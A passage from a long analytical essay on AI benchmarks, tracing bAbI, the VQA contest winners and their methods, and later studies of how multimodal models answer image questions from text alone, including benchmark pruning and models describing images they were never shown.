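An LSTM averaged 49% accuracy. Weston and colleagues' improved memory network, which stores each sentence of the story and looks up the ones it needs, averaged 93% and passed 16 of the 20 tasks. However, its training data also marked which sentences mattered for each answer.

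Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, were the first to pass all 20 with a method that learned from the answers alone. Their network has a set of memory slots, each with a fixed key w and changing contents h. When a new sentence s arrives, the network decides how far to update each slot with a gate:

g = σ(s·h + s·w)

The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. One product is large when the sentence resembles the slot's contents, and the other when it resembles the slot's key. Suppose one slot stands for Mary and another for a ball, and the story says that Mary picked up the ball. Both keys match, so both slots change, and the ball's slot records that Mary has it. If a later sentence says that Mary went to the garden, it matches the contents of the ball's slot even though it does not mention the ball, so the network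 can update the ball's location too.

This network trained on 10,000 questions for each task. Weston and colleagues had set the harder goal of passing with 1,000 or fewer and no hints about which sentences were relevant.

People could also solve the tasks without any learning. In *Reasoning in Vector Space* (2015), Lee, He and colleagues hand-designed a way to store the facts as lists of numbers and got nearly every answer right. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) reports that a simplified version scored 100% on 18 tasks and at least 99.5% on the other two. This suggests that the stories need only a few simple operations, so passing shows that a network can learn those operations from examples but is little evidence that it can handle ordinary language.

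These tasks had shortcuts as well. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on the stories without the questions. These models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks and sometimes matched the full model. Guessing also gets about half the answers right on yes/no tasks, but in other tasks the story itself can give away the answer. In a task about motives, for instance, a story in which John is hungry and goes to the kitchen leaves few things to ask about, so a model can often guess the answer without seeing the question.

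### Which tests led to the methods that beat them

In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the Winograd challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. I think he was about half right. He expected engineers to invent tricks for this one kind of sentence, and the people who tried that failed in 2016. The models that succeeded came from research on general text prediction. Training on pronoun problems helped them, but GPT-3 reached 88.3% without it.

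The challenge did influence some work, and WinoGrande exists because of it. Sakaguchi and colleagues showed that training on WinoGrande also helped on other tests, raising RoBERTa's score on COPA, a test about causes and effects, from 86.4% to 90.6%.

Natural language inference had more influence on the design of models. DIIN and its rivals were networks for comparing two sentences, designed with this task in mind. Another group trained a network on inference data to produce general-purpose summaries of sentences, and Poliak and colleagues adapted it for their hypothesis-only test. But later in 2018 BERT, which was trained on ordinary text before any inference data, scored higher than the specialized designs on MultiNLI.

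The bAbI tasks had the clearest effect, although they were the most artificial of the three and came with the weakest claim. Weston and colleagues had hoped for a cycle in which new tasks exposed weaknesses and researchers designed new methods to fix them. Within a year they could name three new kinds of network that the tasks had influenced. One of these, the end-to-end memory network, later did well on some real text, and Henaff's network got competitive results on questions about children's books.

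The tasks may not have needed these specialized designs in the long run. *MEMO* (2020) reports that its later memory network passed all 20 tasks with an average error of 0.21%. In the same comparison, the Universal Transformer, a variant of the general design behind today's language models, also passed all 20, with an error of 0.29%.

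## What the yearly contest contributed to later systems

The argument for VQA ended with a prediction that a shared dataset and a yearly contest would push research towards more general AI. Current models answer questions about images far better than the systems of 2015, but web data, large language models and more computing power could explain much of the improvement. The contest deserves credit only for progress that its methods, data or rankings helped to bring about.

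### Six contests

The contest ran every year from 2016 to 2021, and the organizers announced the winners at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Teams uploaded their answers to a server (CodaLab in the first year, EvalAI later), which compared them with human answers that the organizers kept secret. The first contest had four events, with open-ended and multiple-choice versions for both photographs and clip art (VQA, 2016). From 2017 the main event used the photographs of VQA v2. The rules on VQA (2021) limited each team to one upload a day and five in total, but allowed ten a day on the debugging questions.

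| Year | Dataset | Winning system | Score (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | VQA v1 | MCB | 66.5 | 83.3 |
| 2017 | VQA v2 | Bottom-up attention | 70.3 | 80.8 |
| 2018 | VQA v2 | Pythia | 72.3 | 80.8 |
| 2019 | VQA v2 | MCAN | about 75 | 80.8 |
| 2020 | VQA v2 | MoVie with MCAN | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| 2021 | VQA v2 | AliceMind | 81.3 | 80.8 |

These are scores on the questions used for the public leaderboard, and the first row is not comparable with the others because the dataset changed. The winners combined many models, as many as 30 in 2017 and 2018. AliceMind, from the Chinese company Alibaba, won the contest in June 2021, but its score of 81.26% comes from news reports in August, such as IT Brief New Zealand's *Alibaba's AI model outperforms humans in global challenge* (2021), and may be for an improved version.

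The reports presented the result as the first time a machine had beaten people at this task. But a program can score higher than the average person by predicting the most popular answer, so the half-point lead does not show that the machine understood images better than people. In the same year, researchers asked people to write questions that the 2020 winner would get wrong, and collected 46,807. One was how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie.

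Scores levelled off soon afterwards. Papers With Code 2's *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on VQA v2 test-std* lists a May 2022 model at 83.62% and an August 2022 model at 84.03%. Google's PaLI-X reached about 86% in 2023. By then, scores were well above human agreement and the test had little left to measure.

### Multiplying everything with everything

MCB, the first winner, addressed how a model combines the question with the image. The best model of 2015 represented each as a list of numbers and multiplied the two lists position by position, so the tenth number from the question was multiplied only by the tenth from the image. Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, wanted to multiply every number from the question by every number from the image. With 2,048 numbers on each side, that makes about 4.2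 million products, and connecting them all to 3,000 possible answers would take 12.5 billion adjustable weights.

Their method gets an approximate result without computing the products:

1. It assigns each of the 2,048 numbers in a list to one of 16,000 bins at random, flips the sign of about half of them at random, and adds up the contents of each bin. The assignments stay fixed from then on.
2. It does the same for the other list.
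3. It combines the two sets of bins by a convolution, an operation that a computer can do quickly with Fourier transforms.

The result is mathematically the same as computing all 4.2 million products and putting them into 16,000 bins. Different products end up in the same bin, so some information is lost, but the classifier needs only 48 million weights.

MCB also used attention. The model divides the image into a grid, combines each cell with the question, and gives each cell a weight. It then summarizes the image as the weighted average of all the cells. For "What color is the dog?", the cells showing the dog should get most of the weight. Fukui and colleagues measured how much each of the two ideas helped on the debugging questions of VQA v1.

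| How the model combines question and image | Without attention (%) | With attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the lists end to end, plus one layer | 58.40 | 58.36 |
| Multiplying position by position | 58.57 | – |
| MCB | 59.83 | 62.50 |

Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) scored 1.3 percentage points higher than multiplying the image and question vectors element by element, and attention added another 2.7. Attention did not improve the model that concatenated the vectors, so its benefit seems to have depended on a good way of combining them. The winning entry's remaining gains came from extra training questions, pretrained word embeddings and averaging seven models. The runner-up scored 64.8%.

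The next year's winners dropped MCB's way of combining the lists and went back to multiplying them position by position. Attention remained in use, but it didn't begin with the contest. Researchers had already used it for translation and captions, and several groups had tried it on VQA in 2015. The contest gave them a common test on which attention visibly improved scores.

### Objects instead of a grid

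In 2017 the winning team came from Adelaide, Canberra and Microsoft. Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, describe a model with a fairly plain design and one important change. Instead of grid cells, it pays attention to objects. A detector, which other researchers had designed for finding objects in photographs, proposes between 10 and 100 regions that might each contain something. The model then weighs them according to the question:

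aᵢ = w · f(vᵢ, q)

α = softmax(a)

v̂ = Σ αᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ describes region i, q describes the question, and f is a small network. The softmax function turns the scores a into positive weights that add up to 1, and v̂ is the weighted average that the rest of the model uses. The team called the detector's part "bottom-up" attention because it picks out objects without using the question.

Teney and colleagues removed each design feature of the model in turn, trained each version three times, and scored it on the validation questions. The model scored 63.15% with object features and 59.35% with the best grid features. The gain was larger on number questions, from 37.74% to 42.87%, which makes sense because counting is easier when the objects are already separated. With object features, the model also answered correctly for both images in 34.66% of the balanced pairs, compared with 29.49% with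 grid features. The improvement therefore came from better visual information, and not just from better use of the priors.

Another change had more to do with how the test was scored. Earlier models learned to pick one right answer for each question. The 2017 model learned to predict the credit each answer would get under the VQA accuracy formula, so an answer given by two of the ten people counted as partly right. The older kind of output scored 60.47%. Some of the gain from this change reflects real ambiguity in the questions, but the model also learned the scoring rule.

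The contest helped spread the object features. *Beyond Bilinear* (2017) describes an entry that refined MCB's approach and tied for second place with 68.16%. After the contest, the team switched to the winners' object features and reached 70.92% by averaging eight models, slightly above the 70.34% that the winners got from up to 30. For the next three or four years, most systems that worked with images and text used object features of this kind.

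The contest showed that the winners' object-based features worked, but later research changed the explanation of why. The winners had trained their detector on Visual Genome, whose labels cover many objects and attributes. In 2020 Huaizu Jiang and colleagues trained an ordinary grid-based encoder on the same labels, with larger images, and it was about as accurate and ran much faster. Much of the advantage therefore came from richer training data, not from dividing the picture into objects.

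### A year of tuning

Once a good design is available, a leaderboard encourages teams to improve it step by step. The 2018 winner, Facebook's *Pythia v0.1* (Jiang, Natarajan and colleagues, 2018), did this with the previous winner's model.

| Change | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| The 2017 model | 65.32 |
| Small changes to the network | 66.91 |
| A different schedule for the speed of learning | 68.05 |
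| A newer object detector, adjusted during training | 68.49 |
| More training questions, and mirrored images | 69.24 |
| Grid features added to the objects | 69.81 |
| Always using 100 regions | 70.01 |

Changing the training schedule gained 1.14 points, almost as much as MCB had gained over simple multiplication. To use mirrored images, Jiang and colleagues had to swap the words "left" and "right" in the questions and answers. They added the last two changes after the deadline.

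Combining models raised scores more than most of the ideas did. Thirty copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, reached 70.96% when combined, and thirty networks trained in different ways reached 72.18%. Researchers learn little about vision or reasoning from this kind of gain.

The contest left useful software behind, since the team behind Pythia, the 2018 winner, published all of its code. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019) presents a model that can read text in photographs, built on a revised Pythia. According to the paper, Pythia took its object features from the 2017 winner, whose attention mechanism resembled that of the 2016 winner. For three years, methods accumulated steadily from one contest to the next, as the organizers had hoped.

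### Borrowing from language models

In 2019 the contest's winners came from Hangzhou Dianzi University, and the main idea came from machine translation. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Modular Co-Attention Networks for Visual Question Answering*, adapted the Transformer, a network that Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017. Its basic operation is

softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

A list of d numbers, q, represents an item such as a word, and the rows of K and V represent the items it can draw on. The product qKᵀ gives each of those items a relevance score, the softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the result is a weighted average of the rows of V.

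In each layer of the new model, MCAN, each word in the question draws on the other words, and each region of the image draws on the other regions and on the words. A single-layer version in which regions drew only on words scored 64.8% on the validation questions. Letting words draw on each other raised this to 65.2%, and letting regions do the same raised it to 65.4%. Stacking layers helped more, with two layers scoring 66.2% and six scoring 67.2%, though eight were no better than six. Earlier attempts to stack attention layers for VQA had gained very little, so the design was an advance on this task.

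The next winner, *MoVie* (2020), added a part for counting. It adapted FiLM, the method that had done so well on CLEVR. Joined to a large version of MCAN, this part raised the score on number questions from 55.68% to 57.05% and the overall score from 72.59% to 72.91%. A method developed on pictures of cubes and spheres thus helped with photographs, but it added only about a third of a point overall. The winning entry scored 76.29%, and most of the difference between that and 72.91% presumably came from combining models.

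Meanwhile, several groups had begun to apply BERT's training method, predicting missing words, to images and text together. The first such models, including ViLBERT, LXMERT and VisualBERT, appeared in 2019. They learned to fill in words hidden from a caption with the help of the picture, or to judge whether a caption and a picture belonged together, and were then trained further to answer questions. They used object features from detectors like the one in the 2017 winner. Batra and Parikh, from the VQA team, helped develop ViLBERT.

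The gain from pretraining was small at first. OpenCodePapers, a site that collects published results, lists VisualBERT at 71.0% on VQA v2 and a single MCAN model, which had no such pretraining, at 70.9%. Larger pretrained models did better, and by 2021 the approach had won.

### Reading clocks

The system that passed the human score combined many earlier techniques. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering*, pretrained it on about nine million pairs of images and sentences, including the questions from VQA v2 and GQA, and on three million more captioned images from the web. It represented each image through objects, grid cells and square patches, and combined the answers of several models by voting. For most questions it still chose from a list of 3,129 answers, the same number as the 2017 winner, whose developers had kept every answer that was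 correct more than eight times in the training data.

To find what the system still lacked, Yan and colleagues collected the questions it answered with very low confidence and used a standard clustering program to group similar ones. Two groups stood out, one of questions about text in the picture and the other of questions about the time on a clock. The team built a separate program for each, along with a small network that selects which program should answer.

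The clock program finds the clock in the photograph and estimates the positions of the two hands. It learned from about 9,000 labelled clocks. Its training penalized inconsistent positions. For example, the hour hand should be halfway between two numbers when the minute hand points to six.

Adding a clock reader is good engineering, and a broad set of questions helped reveal the gaps. But it's hard to see this as progress towards general intelligence, which Yan and colleagues seem to have in mind when they call human performance on VQA "an important milestone in artificial intelligence". The clock reader improves only the answers to clock questions, while a person who learns to read a clock can use the same ability to read a pressure gauge or a compass.

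### What current models kept

The companies behind the leading commercial models publish little about how those models work, so open models are easier to study. Many open models follow the design of LLaVA, which Haotian Liu and colleagues released in 2023. The table compares its improved version, LLaVA-1.5, with the contest's winners up to 2020.

| Part | Contest winners, 2016–2020 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
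| Image encoder | Trained on photographs that people had labelled | CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text from the web |
| Form of the image | Grid cells or detected objects | 576 square patches |
| Question | A small network, trained mostly on VQA questions | A large language model |
| Combining the two | Attention designed for VQA | The language model's own attention |
| Answer | A choice from about 3,000 | Text of any length |

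Almost every part of the contest systems has since changed. Object detectors were the first to be dropped, because they were slow, recognized only a limited vocabulary of objects, and could miss the background. Later systems also dropped compact bilinear pooling and the fixed list of answers.

The idea that survived is to represent an image as a list of parts and let the question determine which parts matter. But the link from the contest to LLaVA is indirect. In LLaVA, a small network converts the 576 image patches into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them with the attention it already uses for text, which comes from translation research. VisualBERT had put image regions and words through one network in 2019, so VQA researchers had at least tried the arrangement. Nobody can tell whether language researchers would have reached it as quickly without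 them.

### Captions, language models and scale

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, arguably did the most to replace the contest's methods. OpenAI trained two networks, one for images and one for text, to match each picture in a large batch with the text that accompanied it on the web. This training required no hand-written questions or boxes drawn around objects. CLIP cannot answer open-ended questions by itself, but it recognizes a far wider range of things than a detector trained on Visual Genome. Even AliceMind used CLIP features in 2021, so by then progress in the contest depended partly on work done outside it.

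Large language models supplied most of what later systems did not get from the contest. Training on a large part of the web teaches a model what a vegetarian pizza is and why people wear glasses, while a model could learn only a tiny amount of this kind of knowledge from the VQA questions.

The clearest evidence for these rival causes comes from Flamingo, a model that DeepMind released in 2022. DeepMind connected an image encoder, trained in the same way as CLIP, to a large language model and trained the connection on web pages and captioned images and videos. With only 32 worked examples and no training on VQA v2, Flamingo scored 67.6% on it. The 2017 winner's single model had scored 65.67% after training on hundreds of thousands of questions. Most of the ability to answer VQA questions can therefore come from data unrelated to VQA.

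Flamingo's developers used VQA v2 as one of five tests for comparing possible designs, so the benchmark could influence the model even if the model never trained on its questions. But any reasonable set of questions about images could have served the same purpose, so this is evidence that a shared test is useful, but not that VQA in particular was needed.

### The questions as training data

The dataset has probably affected later systems more directly than the contest's network designs have. The first LLaVA was trained on 158,000 conversations and descriptions of COCO photographs, which GPT-4 had written from captions and object positions. It was good at conversations about pictures but did badly on tests that require short answers.

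Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 partly on questions from existing datasets. Of about 665,000 training conversations, 83,000 came from VQA v2 and 147,000 from GQA, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, together about a third of the total. Each VQA v2 conversation contains the questions about one image. These datasets' questions came with an added instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, so that the model would not learn to be equally brief everywhere else.

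When Liu and colleagues added only VQA v2 to LLaVA's training data, its score on MME, a test of yes/no questions about images, rose from 809.6 to 1,197.0 out of 2,000. Adding the instruction about short answers raised it to 1,323.8. On MM-Vet, where models write their answers freely, the score rose from 25.5 to 27.7 out of 100 with VQA v2, then fell to 26.3 with the instruction. The questions seem to have taught the model to answer in the form a test requires, and much less about seeing or reasoning. Some of MME's pictures also come from COCO, which would have helped a model trained on COCO photographs.

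Other developers have used the data in the same way. InstructBLIP, another 2023 model, was trained partly on VQA v2. So was Molmo (2024), even though its developers collected new image descriptions from people to avoid copying the output of commercial models. A million questions written by people, with ten answers each, are useful for training despite their faults as a test. Some of those faults, including the language priors, do carry over.

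### A prize for the contest

In October 2025 the contest's organizers received the Mark Everingham Prize at ICCV, another large computer vision conference. VQA lists the recipients as Aishwarya Agrawal, Yash Goyal, Ayush Shrivastava, Dhruv Batra, Devi Parikh and their contributors. The awards committee praised them for "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research".

The praise seems accurate. A Google Scholar search for "visual question answering" finds 73 papers from 2015 and about 3,400 from 2021, a nearly fiftyfold increase. AI research as a whole also grew quickly over those years, but not by that much.

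The Everingham Prize rewards a "selfless contribution" that benefits other researchers, according to *Aishwarya Agrawal awarded Everingham Prize 2025* (2025), an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute where Agrawal works. The award is good evidence that experts in the field found the contest useful, and this recognition matters because running a server and a workshop for six years otherwise earns little credit. It does not show what would have happened without the contest, and the committee did not claim that VQA had moved AI towards general intelligence. Mila went further and called the contests "crucial in the development of AI models" that can reason about images, a causal claim that a prize committee is in no better position to check than anyone else.

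### Can a misleading score rank models correctly?

One defense of VQA is that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, as Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). An accuracy of 80% on one dataset is a poor guide to accuracy on others. But if model A beats model B on one dataset, A will often beat B on another, and researchers who keep choosing the better model will make progress.

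The best evidence that model rankings carry over to new data comes from ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset of the same size with different categories and noisier labels. When they retrained the main ImageNet models on it, the models ranked in the same order.

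VQA-CP, a split meant to penalize the use of priors, allows a similar check for visual question answering, because Agrawal and colleagues retrained six models on it. Of the 15 pairs of models, 14 rank in the same order on VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2, and only the stacked attention model and the modular network swap places. MCB is first on both by a wide margin. The same is true of the two v1 versions. By this count, the ranking held up very well, although every score fell by more than 20 points.

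The count is a little generous, though. Two of the six are the blind model and the program that gives the most common answer, which any test should place last. Three of the others were within half a point of each other on VQA v2. Of these three, the modular network beat the best model of 2015 by a hundredth of a point on the ordinary test and by almost eight points on VQA-CP. The pair counts as an agreement because the order is the same, but no one could have predicted the larger gap from the ordinary test. So Hardt's argument works here for large gaps, such as MCB's lead of more than seven points, and fails for small ones, which are common on a leaderboard. Teams can also close small gaps by averaging more models, and the ranking then compares the entries rather than the ideas behind them.

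There is some evidence that the contest's rankings carried over to practical use. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* reports that the revised Pythia was the most accurate single model on both VQA v2 and a dataset based on VizWiz, whose images and questions come from blind people and differ a lot from those in VQA.

The ranking stopped being useful once researchers compared models trained on VQA v2 with general models that were not. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models lists scores of 77.8% for Gemini Ultra and 77.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4V, neither of which had been fine-tuned on the dataset. Both are below AliceMind's 81.26% and well below PaLI-X. Yet GPT-4V could explain a joke in a cartoon or read a chart, while AliceMind could do little except pick a short answer. Part of the gap comes from scoring answers by exact match. In a comparison like this, the score measures how closely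 a model has been fitted to one dataset, so rankings are useful only among models fitted to the same degree.

### Too many teams on one dataset

Ranking also requires many researchers to use the same test, which has drawbacks. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. In most research areas, though not in natural language processing, papers increasingly concentrated on a few datasets. Many of these had been built for other tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

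Koch and colleagues see some benefit in concentration, since shared datasets let people compare results and agree on what counts as progress. But they worry that a whole field can end up optimizing for the quirks of a few datasets, and that a small group of institutions gets to decide which problems are important.

The VQA contest had some of both effects. Zitnick and colleagues planned in 2016 to replace the questions as they became too easy. The organizers replaced them once, with VQA v2, which they then used for five consecutive contests. They also added contests beside the main one. VQA's *Visual Question Answering and Dialog Workshop* (2019) lists contests on GQA, on questions about text in images, and on conversations about a picture. By 2021, according to VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop* (2021), the organizers had dropped the GQA contest and added one for captions that mention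 text.

These additions broadened the skills the contest covered more than the pictures it used. COCO supplied the photographs for VQA v1 and v2, OK-VQA and LLaVA's conversations, and some of those in Visual Genome and therefore in GQA. These photographs mostly show everyday things in reasonable light and focus, whereas a blind person who photographs a tin of soup to find out what is in it will often cut off half the label.

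## Blind answering in tests of current models

Once scores on VQA v2 had passed human agreement, developers of multimodal models, which accept both images and text, needed harder tests. MMMU, published in 2024, has college-level questions from many academic subjects, most of them multiple choice. A harder version, MMMU-Pro, was made partly by removing the questions that language models could answer from the text alone. MMStar also excludes questions that language models got right without the image, and its final questions were then chosen by hand. VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding with videos of rooms. A program generated most of its 5,130 questions from templates, such as one for an object's longest dimension in centimeters.

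MMMU revived the broad claim that researchers had made for VQA in 2015. The paper's title includes the words "Benchmark for Expert AGI" (artificial general intelligence). MMMU has a list of academic subjects instead of the 2015 list of abilities, and lettered options instead of one-word answers, but the argument is still that varied questions with automatic marking can test a general ability. The argument also has the same gap, since pairing a medical question with a scan doesn't establish that a model needs the scan to answer it.

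### Knowledge and patterns

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), Brown, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 847 multiple-choice questions from MMMU without the images. It got 52.3% right, roughly twice what guessing would give. They distinguish two kinds of shortcut that can produce such a score.

A knowledge shortcut relies on something the model learned about the world in training. "How tall is the refrigerator?" has a fairly predictable answer because most refrigerators are about the same height. A statistical shortcut relies on a regularity in the test. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". CV-Bench, another test of spatial understanding, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase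 is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one.

VQA models in 2015 had little world knowledge, so they depended mostly on regularities in the dataset. Current models can draw on both. Brown and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, built on language models of three sizes. On MMMU, the blind score rose with size, and a larger language model helped more than access to the images did. On VSI-Bench, the blind scores stayed flat. A larger language model contains more factual knowledge, but it has no advance information about patterns specific to one benchmark, such as counting questions whose answer is usually "2".

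The two kinds sometimes overlap. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with little variation. A model could learn this from the test's answers or from text about kitchens.

### Training a model on the test

A blind run shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn from the test's regularities. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers train a model on their own test before they release it. The procedure is:

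1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Take Qwen2-7B, a fairly small text-only language model, and train it further on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, still without images.
4. Repeat this until each part has been the fifth one, so that every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. For a question with a numerical answer, the score depends on how close the model's answer is. The table compares the average scores before and after this training.

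| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The gains were largest on the two tests with template questions. Some of VSI-Bench's gain could have come from having questions about the same room in both the training and scoring parts. But when the researchers kept all the questions about a room in the same part, the gain fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0.

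A blind test without training would have missed much of this. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to chance. After training, it scored 29.5 and 39.1.

On MMMU, the training produced no gain by this measure, though it raised accuracy by 5.4 points. GPT-4o's 52.3% therefore probably reflects knowledge more than patterns in the test. Brown and colleagues caution that a small gain is only a lower limit on how far such patterns can be exploited, since a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

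Even developers who don't train a model on test answers still train on questions from the same source, which have the same regularities. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's method, using different rooms, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. The gain with the videos is weak evidence that the model became much better at understanding space, because its blind score rose almost as much.

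### What pruning achieved

Brown and colleagues then removed the questions that were easiest to guess. For VSI-Bench, they wrote a filter for each type of question. The filter for size questions, for example, dropped those whose answer was close to the average for that object. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

With those questions removed, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored 32.0 without the videos, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with them, down from 57.1. The gain from adding the videos therefore rose from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. An automatic version, which repeatedly removes the most guessable questions and rescores the rest, raised the gain to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. It works like the adversarial filtering behind WinoGrande, but uses a model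 that is given only the text.

The benefit of pruning VSI-Bench varied by model. The gain from vision grew from 19.2 points to 26.0 for Cambrian-S, a model specialized in spatial reasoning, but hardly changed for most of the others, which had not learned the benchmark's patterns. Pruning also changed what the test covers, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and only 2% of the easy ones. Two methods of finding guessable questions flagged 1,132 questions between them, but only 68 were flagged by both.

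On MMMU, the researchers removed the 100 questions that Qwen2-7B's training had helped with most. LLaVA-OneVision's gain from seeing the images rose from 6.7 points to 7.5, well within the range that random removal produced. Filtering out patterns can't do much to reduce blind answering when models answer from knowledge.

### Descriptions of images that were never there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Adding a typical evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Asadi and colleagues call the imaginary image a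 mirage.

They next ran four models on six widely used tests with and without the images, keeping the prompts otherwise the same. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across tests and was highest on the medical ones.

They also trained a text-only model, much smaller than any of the four, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a very large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen in training, this model outscored every leading multimodal model and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%, though the radiologists could presumably see the X-rays. This is more striking than the 2015 result, in which the blind model beat people who couldn't see the images either. But the small model probably succeeded for the same reason, by learning the test's typical answers, so its score is much stronger evidence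 about ReXVQA than about who should read X-rays.

### Why models did worse when told to guess

Some test designers look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five.

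Their explanation is that the model answers in two ways. When it is told that the image is missing, it answers cautiously from obvious clues, such as which option is most common in general. When it answers as if there were an image, it makes up one that suits the question, and this seems to bring in associations that it would not use otherwise. Suppose a question asks which disease a slide shows. When told to guess, the model might pick the most common disease on the list. When it answers as if it had the slide, it may make up the kind that examiners like to use with such a question and choose the disease that goes with it.

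This is plausible, but Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred it from the scores and did not look inside the models. The wording of the prompts may also matter, because the guessing prompt asked the model to explain its choice. Some of the associations may come from the tests themselves, which are public and may have been in the training data. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose on two tests when the prompt named the test, but that can't explain the difference between guessing and imagining, since both prompts included the name.

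Whatever the cause, the practical consequence is that asking for a guess underestimates how many questions a model can answer without the image.

### How much of a blind score is luck

On the version of MMMU-Pro that Asadi and colleagues used, which has 1,730 questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 829 questions (47.9%) correctly without images and scored 76.0% with them. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy without images. As on VQA v1, that share includes lucky guesses, so the images contributed more than the remaining 37% suggests.

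But someone who knows nothing would get 25%. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks an option at random. Then:

- Without images, GPT-5.1 knew about 529 answers and guessed the other 1,201. A quarter of the guesses, about 300, were right, which makes 829.
- With images, it knew about 1,176 answers and guessed 554. About 138 guesses were right, which makes about 1,315, or 76%.

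The text alone therefore supplied 529 of the 1,176 known answers, or 45%. The same 63% ratio could come from a test whose text gives no clues to the answers. A model that scored 25% by guessing without the images and 40% with them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy, even though only the images helped it answer.

Some of the 529 answers are legitimate, because the question contains enough information for a well-read student to answer it without the image. Other questions have three implausible options or were in the training data, and the blind score counts all of these cases together.

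The table repeats the calculation for three models, using the numbers of correct blind answers that Asadi and colleagues report. MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, and MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, both give five options per question, so guessing scores 20%.

| Test | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Share kept (%) | Share kept after subtracting guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
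| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
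| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them. This is an exception to Asadi and colleagues' statement that, in every pairing of model and test, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy that images added. After subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, images also added more than text for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the three models, depended least on the text in all three tests.

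Lucky guesses also affect attempts to filter a test. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed randomly and independently, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives a clearer example. Without the image, at least one of five models was right on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while at least one of five random guessers would be right on 69.9%. The figure for open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, 17.5%, is more useful because guessing rarely succeeds without options to choose from.

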